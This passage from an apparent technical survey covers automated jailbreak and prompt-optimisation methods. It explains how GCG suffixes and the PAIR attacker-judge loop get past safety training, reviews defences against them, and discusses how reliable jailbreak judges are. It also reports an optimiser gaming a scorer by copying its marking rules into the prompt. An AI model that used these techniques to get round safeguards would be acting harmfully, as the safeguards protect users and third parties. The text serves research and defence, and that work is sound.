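**Filtering improbable text.** GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish, so they have high perplexity, the usual measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. If a model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Jain and colleagues tested a filter that blocks prompts above a perplexity limit, which they set just high enough to let through every AdvBench request when it had no suffix. The filter caught all the GCG prompts for four models and 99% of those for a fifth. A second version caught all of them by checking the text in short stretches, because a fluent request can lower the perplexity of the whole prompt.

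The filter also blocked an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked short stretches of text, which is too many for a public service to reject outright. Jain and colleagues suggest using it to decide which prompts need further checks. Making GCG also search for probable text greatly weakened the attack, much as fluency penalties weakened the interpretability searches on Gemma. But the filter is designed to detect only strange wording, so it offers little protection against a jailbreak written in normal sentences.

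**Paraphrasing** uses another model, ChatGPT in these tests, to rewrite the prompt before the target model sees it. The rewrite usually keeps the request and drops the suffix.

The **retokenising** defence randomly splits some tokens into smaller pieces. The text stays the same, but the model no longer receives the exact token sequence that the search optimised. The table shows attack success rates in percent for both defences.

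| Target model | No suffix | GCG | GCG, paraphrased | GCG, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 79 | 5 | 52 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31 | 96 | 33 | 52 |
| Alpaca-7B | 95 | 96 | 88 | not reported |

Paraphrasing almost completely removed the effect of the suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped Alpaca little, since that model complies with nearly everything anyway, and the small improvement came from ChatGPT declining to paraphrase some harmful prompts. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10 to 15%. Jain and colleagues showed that someone with white-box access to the paraphraser could make it reproduce an attack, though this would be much harder if the paraphraser were secret.

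Retokenising was a weaker defence. It did not protect a third model, Falcon, and it slightly raised compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix, perhaps because safety training had used only normally split text. It also made ordinary answers somewhat worse.

**Adversarial training** means attacking a model during training and teaching it to resist the attacks. It is the standard defence for image classifiers, where an attack can take a single gradient calculation. GCG takes five or six orders of magnitude more computation, so Jain and colleagues trained on jailbreaks written by people instead. GCG's success rate stayed at 95 to 96%. When they also trained the model to make the harmful answers less likely, it began repeating the same word for almost any prompt.

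*HarmBench* (2024), a comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models, made it practical to train a model against GCG. A single GCG attack took about 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, so the training method kept a pool of suffixes and updated them a little at each step instead of starting again. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The trained model scored 6.0 out of 10 on a test of general conversational ability, slightly below the 6.5 of a comparable model. The training also helped against every other attack in the comparison, but less against those unlike GCG, particularly ones in which a language model writes the jailbreak in ordinary prose.

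### Token search in 2026

Published results on newer models are mixed. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports GCG attacks on three open models, with GPT-4o judging whether they succeeded. The attacks succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The rate for GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3% on harmful coding requests, possibly because harmful intent is harder to recognise in code.

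Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but their comparison of three models is weak evidence for this. The models come from three developers with different safety training, and *HarmBench* found no link between size and robustness within six model families. The search budget was also small, so a larger search might have found more attacks on the biggest model.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each, mostly at success rates above 90%. However, they considered gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommended methods that work directly on text. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote GCG-style search algorithms that outperformed more than 30 published ones. A low score for standard GCG is therefore now weaker evidence that a model can resist token search.

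Defences against transferred suffixes have improved too. Without using any example attacks, Wertheizer and colleagues trained a small add-on that makes a model represent harmful prompts differently from how a second, fixed model does. On Mistral-7B, the add-on cut the success rate of transferred suffixes from 36% to 1.1%. The rate was also at most 1.1% on the other four models, and none of the models began giving garbled answers to harmless questions. An earlier defence that also works on internal representations had garbled 77% of such answers on Llama-3-8B.

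This evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, with at most 14 billion parameters. The add-on also protects less well against an attacker who has the defended model's weights. Soft-prompt attacks still succeeded 40 to 88% of the time on the two largest models, though commercial services don't normally accept soft prompts. TAP, an attack that rewords the request, succeeded 42% of the time on Llama-3-8B, compared with 50% without the defence.

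## From Automatic Prompt Engineer to GEPA: language models that write instructions

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu et al., 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which uses a language model instead of gradients to propose prompts. Its successors keep the same loop and mostly change the information the proposing model receives about earlier attempts.

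### Automatic Prompt Engineer

The proposer gets a few pairs of inputs and outputs, such as nouns and their plurals, and has to infer which instruction would have produced them. The search then goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes about 50 candidate instructions.
2. The target model follows each candidate on a small random set of examples, and the scorer measures its accuracy.
3. The system drops the weak candidates and tests the rest on more examples.
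4. Optionally, the proposer writes variants of the best candidates with a similar meaning, and these go back to step 2.
5. The system returns the candidate with the highest score.

The extra rounds in step 4 improved the average candidate but barely changed the best one, so Zhou and colleagues left the step out by default. Writing more candidates at the start helped more, though with diminishing returns.

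They tested the system on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, using 24 short language tasks. Its instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24. Their average score, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of scores, was 0.810, against 0.749 for the human instructions. On 21 harder tasks, the system's instructions matched or beat the standard human prompt 17 times.

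The human instructions for the 24 tasks came from an earlier dataset, and people had checked that they were correct. But a correct instruction may not be the best one for a particular model, and Automatic Prompt Engineer could test dozens before choosing. The result is good evidence that searching works better than writing one sensible instruction, but weaker evidence that it works better than an engineer who also tries many versions.

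The search also tended to overoptimise. On a test of truthfulness, some of the winning instructions made the model give answers like "No comment", which are never false but tell the user very little.

People had already found that starting a model's answer with "Let's think step by step" greatly improved its arithmetic. Automatic Prompt Engineer produced a longer version that became well known. It begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and raised InstructGPT's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 40.7% to 43.0%. On Google's PaLM 2-L, however, it did much worse than the original.

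### What the proposer learns from earlier attempts

Automatic Prompt Engineer's proposer gets a good prompt to vary, but not the prompt's score or the cases where it failed. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which gives the proposer earlier prompts with their accuracies, sorted from worst to best, along with a few examples of the task. The proposer then writes up to eight new prompts per round.

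A numerical puzzle shows how scores alone can guide a language model. The model had to find two hidden numbers using only its past guesses and the error of each. If the errors kept falling from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to try (8, 4) next.

Prompts have no such number line, but the method still found good ones. These are GSM8K accuracies for PaLM 2-L, in percent:

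| Prompt | Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.0 |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way…" | Automatic Prompt Engineer | 58.8 |
| "Let's think step by step." | People | 71.8 |
| "Break this down." | OPRO | 79.9 |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | OPRO | 80.2 |

The two best prompts have little in common, and their scores don't explain why they work. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the proposer written criticism. The system runs a prompt on 64 examples and shows the errors, four at a time, to a language model that describes what in the prompt could have caused them. Another call edits the prompt to fix each problem, and a third paraphrases the result. The system keeps the best four prompts for the next round, a method called beam search. To reduce testing,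 it uses more of its runs on the candidates that look promising.

With GPT-3.5, this method improved on the starting prompt by an average of 15.3%, and outperformed a search through undirected variants, modelled on Automatic Prompt Engineer, by 3.9%. One of the four tasks was detecting jailbreaks, so this kind of search can help defend a model as well as attack it. The test sets had only 150 examples, and Pryzant and colleagues reported the best test score among the final four prompts, which somewhat inflates the figures.

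Evolutionary methods treat prompts as a population. In EvoPrompt, a language model combines existing prompts (crossover) and alters the result (mutation), and high-scoring prompts survive to the next generation. *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoPrompt as one of the standard methods.

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches using DeepSeek-V3 as the target model and DeepSeek-R1 as the proposer. Each older method could try about 300 prompts. The table shows average scores in percent.

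| Method | What the proposer works from | Five reasoning tasks | Three biomedical tasks | Three general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | | 77.5 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| EvoPrompt | Prompts to combine and alter | 81.2 | 75.2 | 89.0 |
| OPRO | Past prompts and scores | 85.5 | 75.8 | 90.1 |
| Pryzant and colleagues' method | Criticism of errors | 88.1 | 75.6 | 93.9 |
| GRACE | Failures and successes together | 94.1 | 82.0 | 96.6 |

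More informative feedback was associated with better prompts on the reasoning and general tasks, while the three older methods nearly tied on the biomedical ones. On the one task where Shi and colleagues plotted progress, criticism brought most of its gains in the first two or three rounds. After that, the prompt filled up with case-specific notes that didn't help with other cases.

They developed GRACE to avoid this. It shows the proposer successes as well as failures, so that a fix is less likely to break something that worked. It rejects any revision that doesn't raise the validation score, and after five rejections in a row, the proposer has to shorten the prompt and make it more general. GRACE tried at most 80 prompts. Its lead still needs confirmation from people who didn't develop it.

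### DSPy and MIPROv2

Many applications call a language model several times. One call may write a search query, for example, and another may answer the question from the search results. If the final answer is wrong, either prompt could be the cause.

DSPy is a programming framework for building such pipelines and optimising their prompts. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) describes one of its techniques, bootstrapping, as a way to find good worked examples for a prompt. DSPy runs the pipeline on training questions and reuses the steps of successful runs as examples.

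MIPROv2, one of DSPy's optimisers, searches for instructions and worked examples together. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) describes as DSPy's way of adjusting the prompts of all the calls. The method fits a statistical model to the scores of the combinations tried so far and uses that model to choose which to try next. The scores indicate which combinations work well, but not what went wrong inside a run.

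### GEPA: reading the whole run

A failed run produces a lot of useful text, including the model's reasoning, its search queries and perhaps a compiler error, but a score reduces all of this to one number. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces an optimiser that gives the text to the proposer. The optimiser, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism with an evolving pool of candidates, each of which is a full set of prompts for the pipeline.

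1. Choose a parent from the pool.
2. Choose which of its prompts to edit, taking them in turn.
3. Run the pipeline on a few training cases and record a trace of each run: the inputs, reasoning and outputs of the chosen call, plus the score and any written feedback on the result.
4. Give the prompt and the traces to a language model, which reflects in writing on what went right or wrong and proposes a revised prompt.
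5. Run the revision on the same few cases, and discard it if the score doesn't improve.
6. Otherwise, score it on all the validation cases and add it to the pool.
7. When the budget runs out, return the candidate with the highest average validation score.

HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from two documents. The pipeline for answering them searches twice, and the prompt for the second search was originally one line telling the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. Through reflection, GEPA expanded this line into long instructions explaining that the second search should find what the first one missed. For example, if the question is about the population of a whole region and the summary covers only one parish, the query should name the region.

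### Choosing a parent from the pool

A search that always picks the candidate with the highest average score as the parent can use its whole budget on small changes to one idea. GEPA also keeps candidates that do best on only a few cases, since they may contain something the top-scoring one lacks.

Suppose there are four candidates in the pool and four validation questions. The first three questions need one document, and the fourth needs two. The scores are invented.

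| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

GEPA first finds the best candidates for each question. These are A and C for question 1, A for questions 2 and 3, and B for question 4. D drops out because it isn't best on any question, even though it has the second-highest average score.

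Next, GEPA removes every candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other scores at least as well on every question and better on at least one. A dominates C, so GEPA removes C. Of the remaining two, A leads on three questions and B on one, so GEPA picks A as the parent with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4.

B has the lowest average in the pool, but it may contain the advice needed for questions with two documents. An edit that fixes B's weakness on simple questions could produce a better prompt than any edit to A. If the budget ran out now, GEPA would still return A.

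Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. The starting prompts averaged 48.8%. Always editing the best candidate raised the average to 54.9%, beam search to 54.0%, and GEPA's rule to 61.3%.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

Reinforcement learning improves a model by changing its weights instead of its prompt. The comparison uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model answer each question several times and makes the better-scoring answers more probable. GRPO used 24,000 runs per task. The table shows Qwen3 8B's test scores in percent and GEPA's total number of runs.

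| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions needing two documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench: precise output rules | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer: checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: getting outside help without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
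| AIME 2025: competition maths | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, AIME, GRPO's changes to the weights helped much more than GEPA's changes to the prompt.

The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO is based on IFBench and counts only the 678 runs GEPA took to find its best prompt. The full search used 3,593. Counting all runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO. IFBench is also one of the tasks where GEPA improved least on the starting prompt. Most of the runs were used for validation, and the proposer learned from at most a few hundred before the best prompt appeared.

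On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0% to 65.2%. MIPROv2 reached 58.7% and TextGrad, which also uses written criticism, reached 59.1%. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's because they contained instructions instead of worked examples. The prompts GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0%, which was higher than MIPROv2 and TextGrad achieved when they optimized prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini directly.

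Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the score so that GEPA searched for instructions that made a model fail while still describing the task correctly. By adding irrelevant trivia, GEPA cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

### When optimisation helps

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain why the same optimiser can work on one task and fail on another. When several prompts get different scores, some of the spread reflects real differences between the prompts, and some comes from the model's randomness:

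expected spread in scores = noise from random answers + real differences between prompts

Both terms are variances. If a prompt gets a question right with probability p, averaging over M answers leaves a noise variance of p(1 − p)/M. If two prompts succeed 50% and 54% of the time, and each is scored on 30 answers, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The worse prompt will then score higher about a third of the time, so an optimiser can't learn much from these scores.

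The real differences between prompts were much larger than the noise on IFBench but smaller than the noise on AIME. Accordingly, both GEPA and a proposer that Gao and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning improved results on IFBench but not on AIME.

Adding more questions reduces the noise, but it can also shrink the real differences between prompts. Advice to draw a diagram might help with geometry and waste effort on algebra, so it looks no better than other advice when averaged over a mixed set. Gao and colleagues therefore trained only on the two AIME questions where candidate prompts differed most. The resulting prompt improved scores on other reasoning benchmarks and on a larger model.

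Another solution is to choose a different prompt for each question. In *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on past results to predict how well a prompt will work on a given question, which avoids testing every candidate on the target model. A prompt tried mostly on easy questions looks better than it is, so their method estimates and removes the effect of the question itself. It beat TextGrad on maths, data analysis and chart-making, with most of the gain coming from hard questions.

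*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) found that edits that made prompts more complex were associated with worse results on maths and on questions needing several facts, and that step-by-step edits were associated with better results on logical tasks. These are correlations across existing prompts, so they don't prove that the edits caused the difference.

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA on two recent open-weight reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the revisions. They also tested SkillOpt, which edits a separate document of advice placed before the prompt. Scores are in percent, and HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer.

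| Task | Model | One-line prompt | Written by hand | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 75.3 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 79.7 | 82.2 | 78.9 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 |

GEPA clearly helped on the maths problems of MATH-500. On HotpotQA it found nothing better than the one-line prompt, although some of its largest gains in 2025 had been on HotpotQA. In the 2025 test, the pipeline had to search for its documents, and GEPA wrote instructions for doing so. In the 2026 test, the model received ten paragraphs that already included the two it needed, which probably left much less for a better prompt to improve.

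Part of the maths gain came from formatting. GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek told the model to give only the final answer and to use exact values instead of decimals, so some answers that had nearly matched the expected ones now matched exactly. This is useful if the application needs that format, but it doesn't make the model better at maths. On Qwen, the longer prompt raised total tokens per answer by 63%, although the answers arrived faster.

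A weaker proposer may fail to find a better prompt. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, GPT-4o-mini revised its own prompts for six tasks. The plain prompts averaged 74.5% and the optimised ones between 74.0% and 74.3%, regardless of how many examples the search had. Prompts with worked examples did better, at 75.8% to 78.3%, though no comparison between the best methods on each task was statistically significant.

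### Overfitting to small example sets

Giummarra and colleagues estimate how large a gain the winning prompt would show on the validation cases by luck alone, if no candidate were really better than the original:

lucky gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of validation cases, k is the number of candidates, and σ is the standard deviation, across cases, of the difference between a candidate's score and the original's. In GEPA's HotpotQA search on DeepSeek, σ was 18.1 points, n was 100 and k was 9, which gives 1.81 × 2.10 = 3.8 points. The winning prompt had gained only 1.3 points on the validation cases, and it did slightly worse than the original on new questions. On MATH-500 the formula gives 3.4 points. GEPA gained 6.0 there, and the improvement remained on new problems.

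The formula is only a rough guide. On Qwen, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on HotpotQA's validation cases and then lost 3.2 on the test.

The drop in accuracy can be much larger. *MAGE* (2026) reports an experiment with 30 training examples in which GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% and the original prompt scored 62.4%. The test had only 50 questions, but the 28-point gap is too large to be explained by the small sample.

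*P^2O* (2026), which combines GEPA with reinforcement learning, argues that the selection step discards prompts that have merely memorised the answers to training questions, because they gain nothing on separate validation questions. This is a good argument against memorisation, and the experiment used 300 validation questions. But a prompt could still be selected because of a lucky validation score, which is more likely with fewer questions.

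Validation questions can also be too similar to the training ones. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) guards against this by putting all questions based on the same source article in the same set. It gives GEPA 24 training and 24 validation tasks, then tests the result on 500 tasks about other topics.

### Comparing models with unoptimised prompts

Benchmarks usually give every model the same prompt, but companies normally tune the prompt for whichever model they choose. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) tested whether this tuning changes which model looks best. They used TextGrad to tune the instructions separately for each of five models from 2024, and compared the rankings before and after on eight tasks.

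They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Five models form ten pairs, so if seven pairs keep their order and three swap, tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Tau averaged 0.23 over the eight tasks, and 0.36 on three tasks where they also optimised worked examples, using MIPRO. On GSM8K, the top-ranked model changed from a closed model to an open one with 8 billion parameters.

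These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once, and small random changes can reorder models with nearly equal scores. None of the five models they tested was a reasoning model. Still, a ranking from one shared prompt is a poor basis for choosing between models with similar scores.

Comparing models would still be unfair if the prompt were optimised for one and reused on the others. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) found that prompts optimised for grammar correction often helped other models too, but the model used in the search gained most.

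### Do stronger models still need it?

Prompt optimisation may become unnecessary with strong reasoning models, because they already work step by step and usually understand a short request. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) found a lot of support for this. They tried four kinds of optimiser on qwen3.8-flash, and none produced a significant gain. On AIME the model solved all 60 problems, which left nothing to improve.

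Some searches made the prompt worse. One method began by rewriting the prompt according to general rules about the model's strengths and weaknesses. In several runs on a financial analysis task, its final prompt scored about 0.13, compared with 0.67 for the original.

Yang and Li distinguish three reasons why a model may fall short:

- It lacks the necessary knowledge. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GEPA made 28 attempts and accepted none of them.
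- It runs out of room to answer. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, every method failed.
- It misunderstands the instructions or the required format. This is the one that a better prompt can fix.

GPT-6's results are the main evidence against the objection. On the financial task, GEPA raised its score from 0.70 to 0.84 (in one place Yang and Li give 0.89). Part of the gain was overoptimisation, because GEPA had inferred the scorer's marking rules from its feedback and copied them into the prompt. Removing those rules lowered the score by 0.035. Yang and Li attribute the remaining gain of about 0.105 to clearer instructions, for example on accounting terms and the order of calculations.

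This is one task with about 20 test examples, and another optimiser found no improvement on it. But the MATH-500 tests also used recent reasoning models, and GEPA beat the handwritten prompts by 3.6 points on both models, with 250 test questions for each.

The objection therefore seems right about general advice such as "Take a deep breath", which was useful for a model that reasoned only when prompted to but probably does little for one that always reasons. Even for a stronger model, the prompt still has to specify which answer format a program accepts or how a company defines a term. An optimiser or a person can work out these details from the model's failures.

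Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how much of this information the original prompt leaves out. The safest approach is to test both prompts on cases the search didn't use, and to keep the original unless the optimised one is clearly better.

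## PAIR: a language model that writes jailbreaks

A language model that can improve a task instruction by seeing where the instruction failed can also improve a jailbreak. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which does this with only black-box access, so it can attack commercial models directly. The prompts PAIR writes are ordinary prose. Chao and colleagues note that PAIR resembles the version of Automatic Prompt Engineer that revises its candidates, though PAIR's proposer is told much more about its task.

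### The loop

The proposer in PAIR is a language model called the attacker. For each forbidden request, the search goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target model answers it. The target has no record of earlier attempts, so each prompt has to work by itself.
3. A judge reads the prompt and the answer and decides whether the answer is a jailbreak.
4. If it is, the search stops and returns the prompt. Otherwise the system adds the prompt, the answer and the score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes a new prompt.

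With each new prompt, the attacker also writes a short comment on what went wrong and what to change, much like the written criticism in Pryzant and colleagues' method.

PAIR solves an easier problem than finding y*, the prompt with the highest expected score. It accepts any prompt whose answer passes the judge once, without estimating how often the prompt would work. Chao and colleagues set the target models to choose the most probable token every time, which makes answers largely repeatable. On a service that samples its answers, a prompt that worked once might fail on the next try.

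One conversation can get stuck on a bad idea, so PAIR runs N separate conversations, or streams, each with at most K prompts. N is the breadth of the search and K its depth. Chao and colleagues used N = 30 and K = 3, which allows at most 90 queries to the target per request. They found that a stream was most likely to succeed on its first or second prompt, and that the attacker began to repeat itself in streams of more than 50 prompts.

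A success on the first prompt can't be due to feedback, so a good part of PAIR's strength may come from trying many different openings. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, illustrate the effect of repetition with an attack that has a 1% chance of success per independent try. Over 90 tries, it works at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. Running 90 streams of one prompt each would show how much PAIR's revisions add.

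PAIR's success also depends on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with the open-weight model Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and less reliable formatting. In another test, removing the worked examples from Mixtral's instructions lowered success from 93% to 76%, and removing the written comments lowered it to 87%. The smaller drop could be due to chance, since the full system scored only 88% on Vicuna in the main experiment.

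### Results and query counts

The main results come from the paper's 2024 revision and cover 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The models tested are now old. The last column gives the average number of queries per successful search.

| Target model | PAIR's success rate (%) | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88 | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 33.0 |
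| GPT-4 | 48 | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4 | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3 | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | none succeeded |

Chao and colleagues attribute the low success rates on Llama-2 and the Claude models to extensive safety training. GCG, the gradient search for suffixes, also had a low success rate on Llama-2, at 2%, compared with 56% on Vicuna.

The PAIR paper lists 256,000 queries per success for GCG on Vicuna and 10 for PAIR, but these counts measure different things. GCG's figure is a fixed budget of 500 rounds with 512 candidates each, and most of these queries don't generate an answer. PAIR's figure is an average that leaves out failed searches, each of which used all 90 queries. It also leaves out calls to the attacker and the judge.

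With failures included, PAIR needed (88 × 10 + 12 × 90) / 88, or about 22 queries to Vicuna for each success. The same calculation for Llama-2 gives about 2,200 instead of 56. PAIR still needed far fewer queries than GCG. It took 34 seconds and cost about three cents per jailbreak on Vicuna, while GCG ran for 1.8 hours on a data-centre GPU.

The company running the target model can see PAIR's queries, which is a disadvantage for an attacker. GCG searches on a copy of an open model, so the company sees only the finished prompt.

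### Choosing a judge

To choose a judge for PAIR, Chao and colleagues collected 100 prompts with their answers, about half of them jailbreaks, and had three experts label each one. The experts agreed about 95% of the time. The table compares six automatic judges with the experts' majority vote. A false alarm is a harmless answer that the judge counts as a jailbreak, and a miss is a jailbreak that it counts as harmless.

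| Judge | Agreement (%) | False alarms (% of harmless answers) | Misses (% of jailbreaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88 | 16 | 7 |
| Classifier from a 2023 jailbreaking competition | 81 | 11 | 30 |
| List of refusal phrases, from the GCG paper | 80 | 23 | 16 |
| Llama Guard | 76 | 7 | 47 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74 | 7 | 51 |
| Small BERT classifier | 66 | 4 | 74 |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier from Meta that missed almost half the jailbreaks. They considered false alarms the worse error because a false alarm counts a harmless answer as a successful attack. Open weights also let other researchers repeat the experiment with exactly the same judge. Chao and colleagues describe Llama Guard's false-alarm rate as the lowest, but it was 7%, compared with 4% for the BERT classifier. The test included only about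 50 harmless answers, so the difference is one or two answers.

A false alarm does more damage than a miss because it ends the search and returns a useless prompt. After a miss, PAIR keeps going and may find another jailbreak. If the judge misses 47% of jailbreaks independently, it will still catch at least one of three with a probability of 90%. The judge also scores up to 90 answers per request, and any harmless one could trigger a false alarm. If each harmless answer had an independent 7% chance of doing so, at least one false alarm in 90 answers would be almost certain. The rate on plain refusals must be much lower than 7%, or PAIR could not have scored 4% on Llama-2 and 0% on Claude 2.1.

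This makes Llama Guard a reasonable choice for comparing attacks. A developer looking for weaknesses in its own model might prefer GPT-4 as the judge, since people can read the flagged answers and discard its false alarms, but won't see jailbreaks that a judge missed.

Error rates also depend on which answers are in the test. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared judges on 300 examples, including 100 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. The list of refusal phrases agreed with the experts only 56% of the time, down from 80% in the earlier test, and Llama Guard missed 61% of jailbreaks. Llama-3-70B, a general chat model with custom instructions, did best, with 91% agreement, 12% false alarms and 6% misses. It became the benchmark's judge, and attacks may not use it during their search.

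### One attack, many success rates

Both papers tested PAIR and GCG on the same 100 requests, with the same target model versions and main settings, but used different judges for the final score. Success rates are in percent. GCG's result on GPT-3.5 uses suffixes found on Vicuna.

| Attack and target | Llama Guard as judge | Llama-3-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna | 88 | 69 |
| GCG on Vicuna | 56 | 80 |
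| PAIR on GPT-3.5 | 51 | 71 |
| GCG on GPT-3.5 | 57 | 47 |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 48 | 34 |

On Vicuna, PAIR beats GCG in the first column but loses to it in the second. GCG's score rises in the second column, as expected from a judge that misses fewer jailbreaks. PAIR's drop is harder to explain, but in the first column Llama Guard both guided PAIR's search and graded the result, so any response it wrongly flagged as a jailbreak counted as a success. On the GPT models, some scores rise and others fall, and some of these changes may come from rerunning the attacks.

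Success rates also depend on the requests. On 50 requests from AdvBench, the benchmark from the GCG paper, Chao and colleagues measured success rates on Vicuna of 98% for GCG and 100% for PAIR. GCG's rate on JailbreakBench was 56%. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 54% of the AdvBench requests and PAIR on 10%, while both failed almost completely on JailbreakBench.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a small version of PAIR, with at most nine answers per request, and graded the answers in three ways. The first counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a trained classifier. The third is a chat model, Qwen3-30B, which checks whether the answer is specific and convincing.

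| Target model | No refusal phrase (%) | Classifier (%) | Qwen3-30B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88 | 60 | 8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 44 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90 | 34 | 20 |

The classifier ranks Llama-2 as the weakest of the three models, while Qwen3-30B ranks it as the strongest. Neither is a perfect reference, and Qwen3-30B had guided PAIR's search in this experiment. But the phrase list is clearly too generous, because it can pass an answer that is incoherent or only repeats the request.

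They also sent Llama-2 each request 100 times, unchanged. For half of the requests, Qwen3-30B classified at least one answer as a jailbreak; in an informal manual check, that share was about 42%. An attack that makes dozens of attempts should therefore be compared with sending the plain request the same number of times.

A newer audit, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), compared judges with human labels on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the jailbreaks, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%, so the same answers would give very different success rates depending on the judge.

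*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels on answers to several attacks, including PAIR and GCG, and found that four specialised judges did little better than chance. This was a hard test, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the result doesn't mean that judges guess at random on obvious refusals. It is relevant to PAIR because a search also returns answers that a judge has already flagged. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, since they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. Collecting several flagged answers per request, instead of stopping at the first, made the evaluation more reliable.

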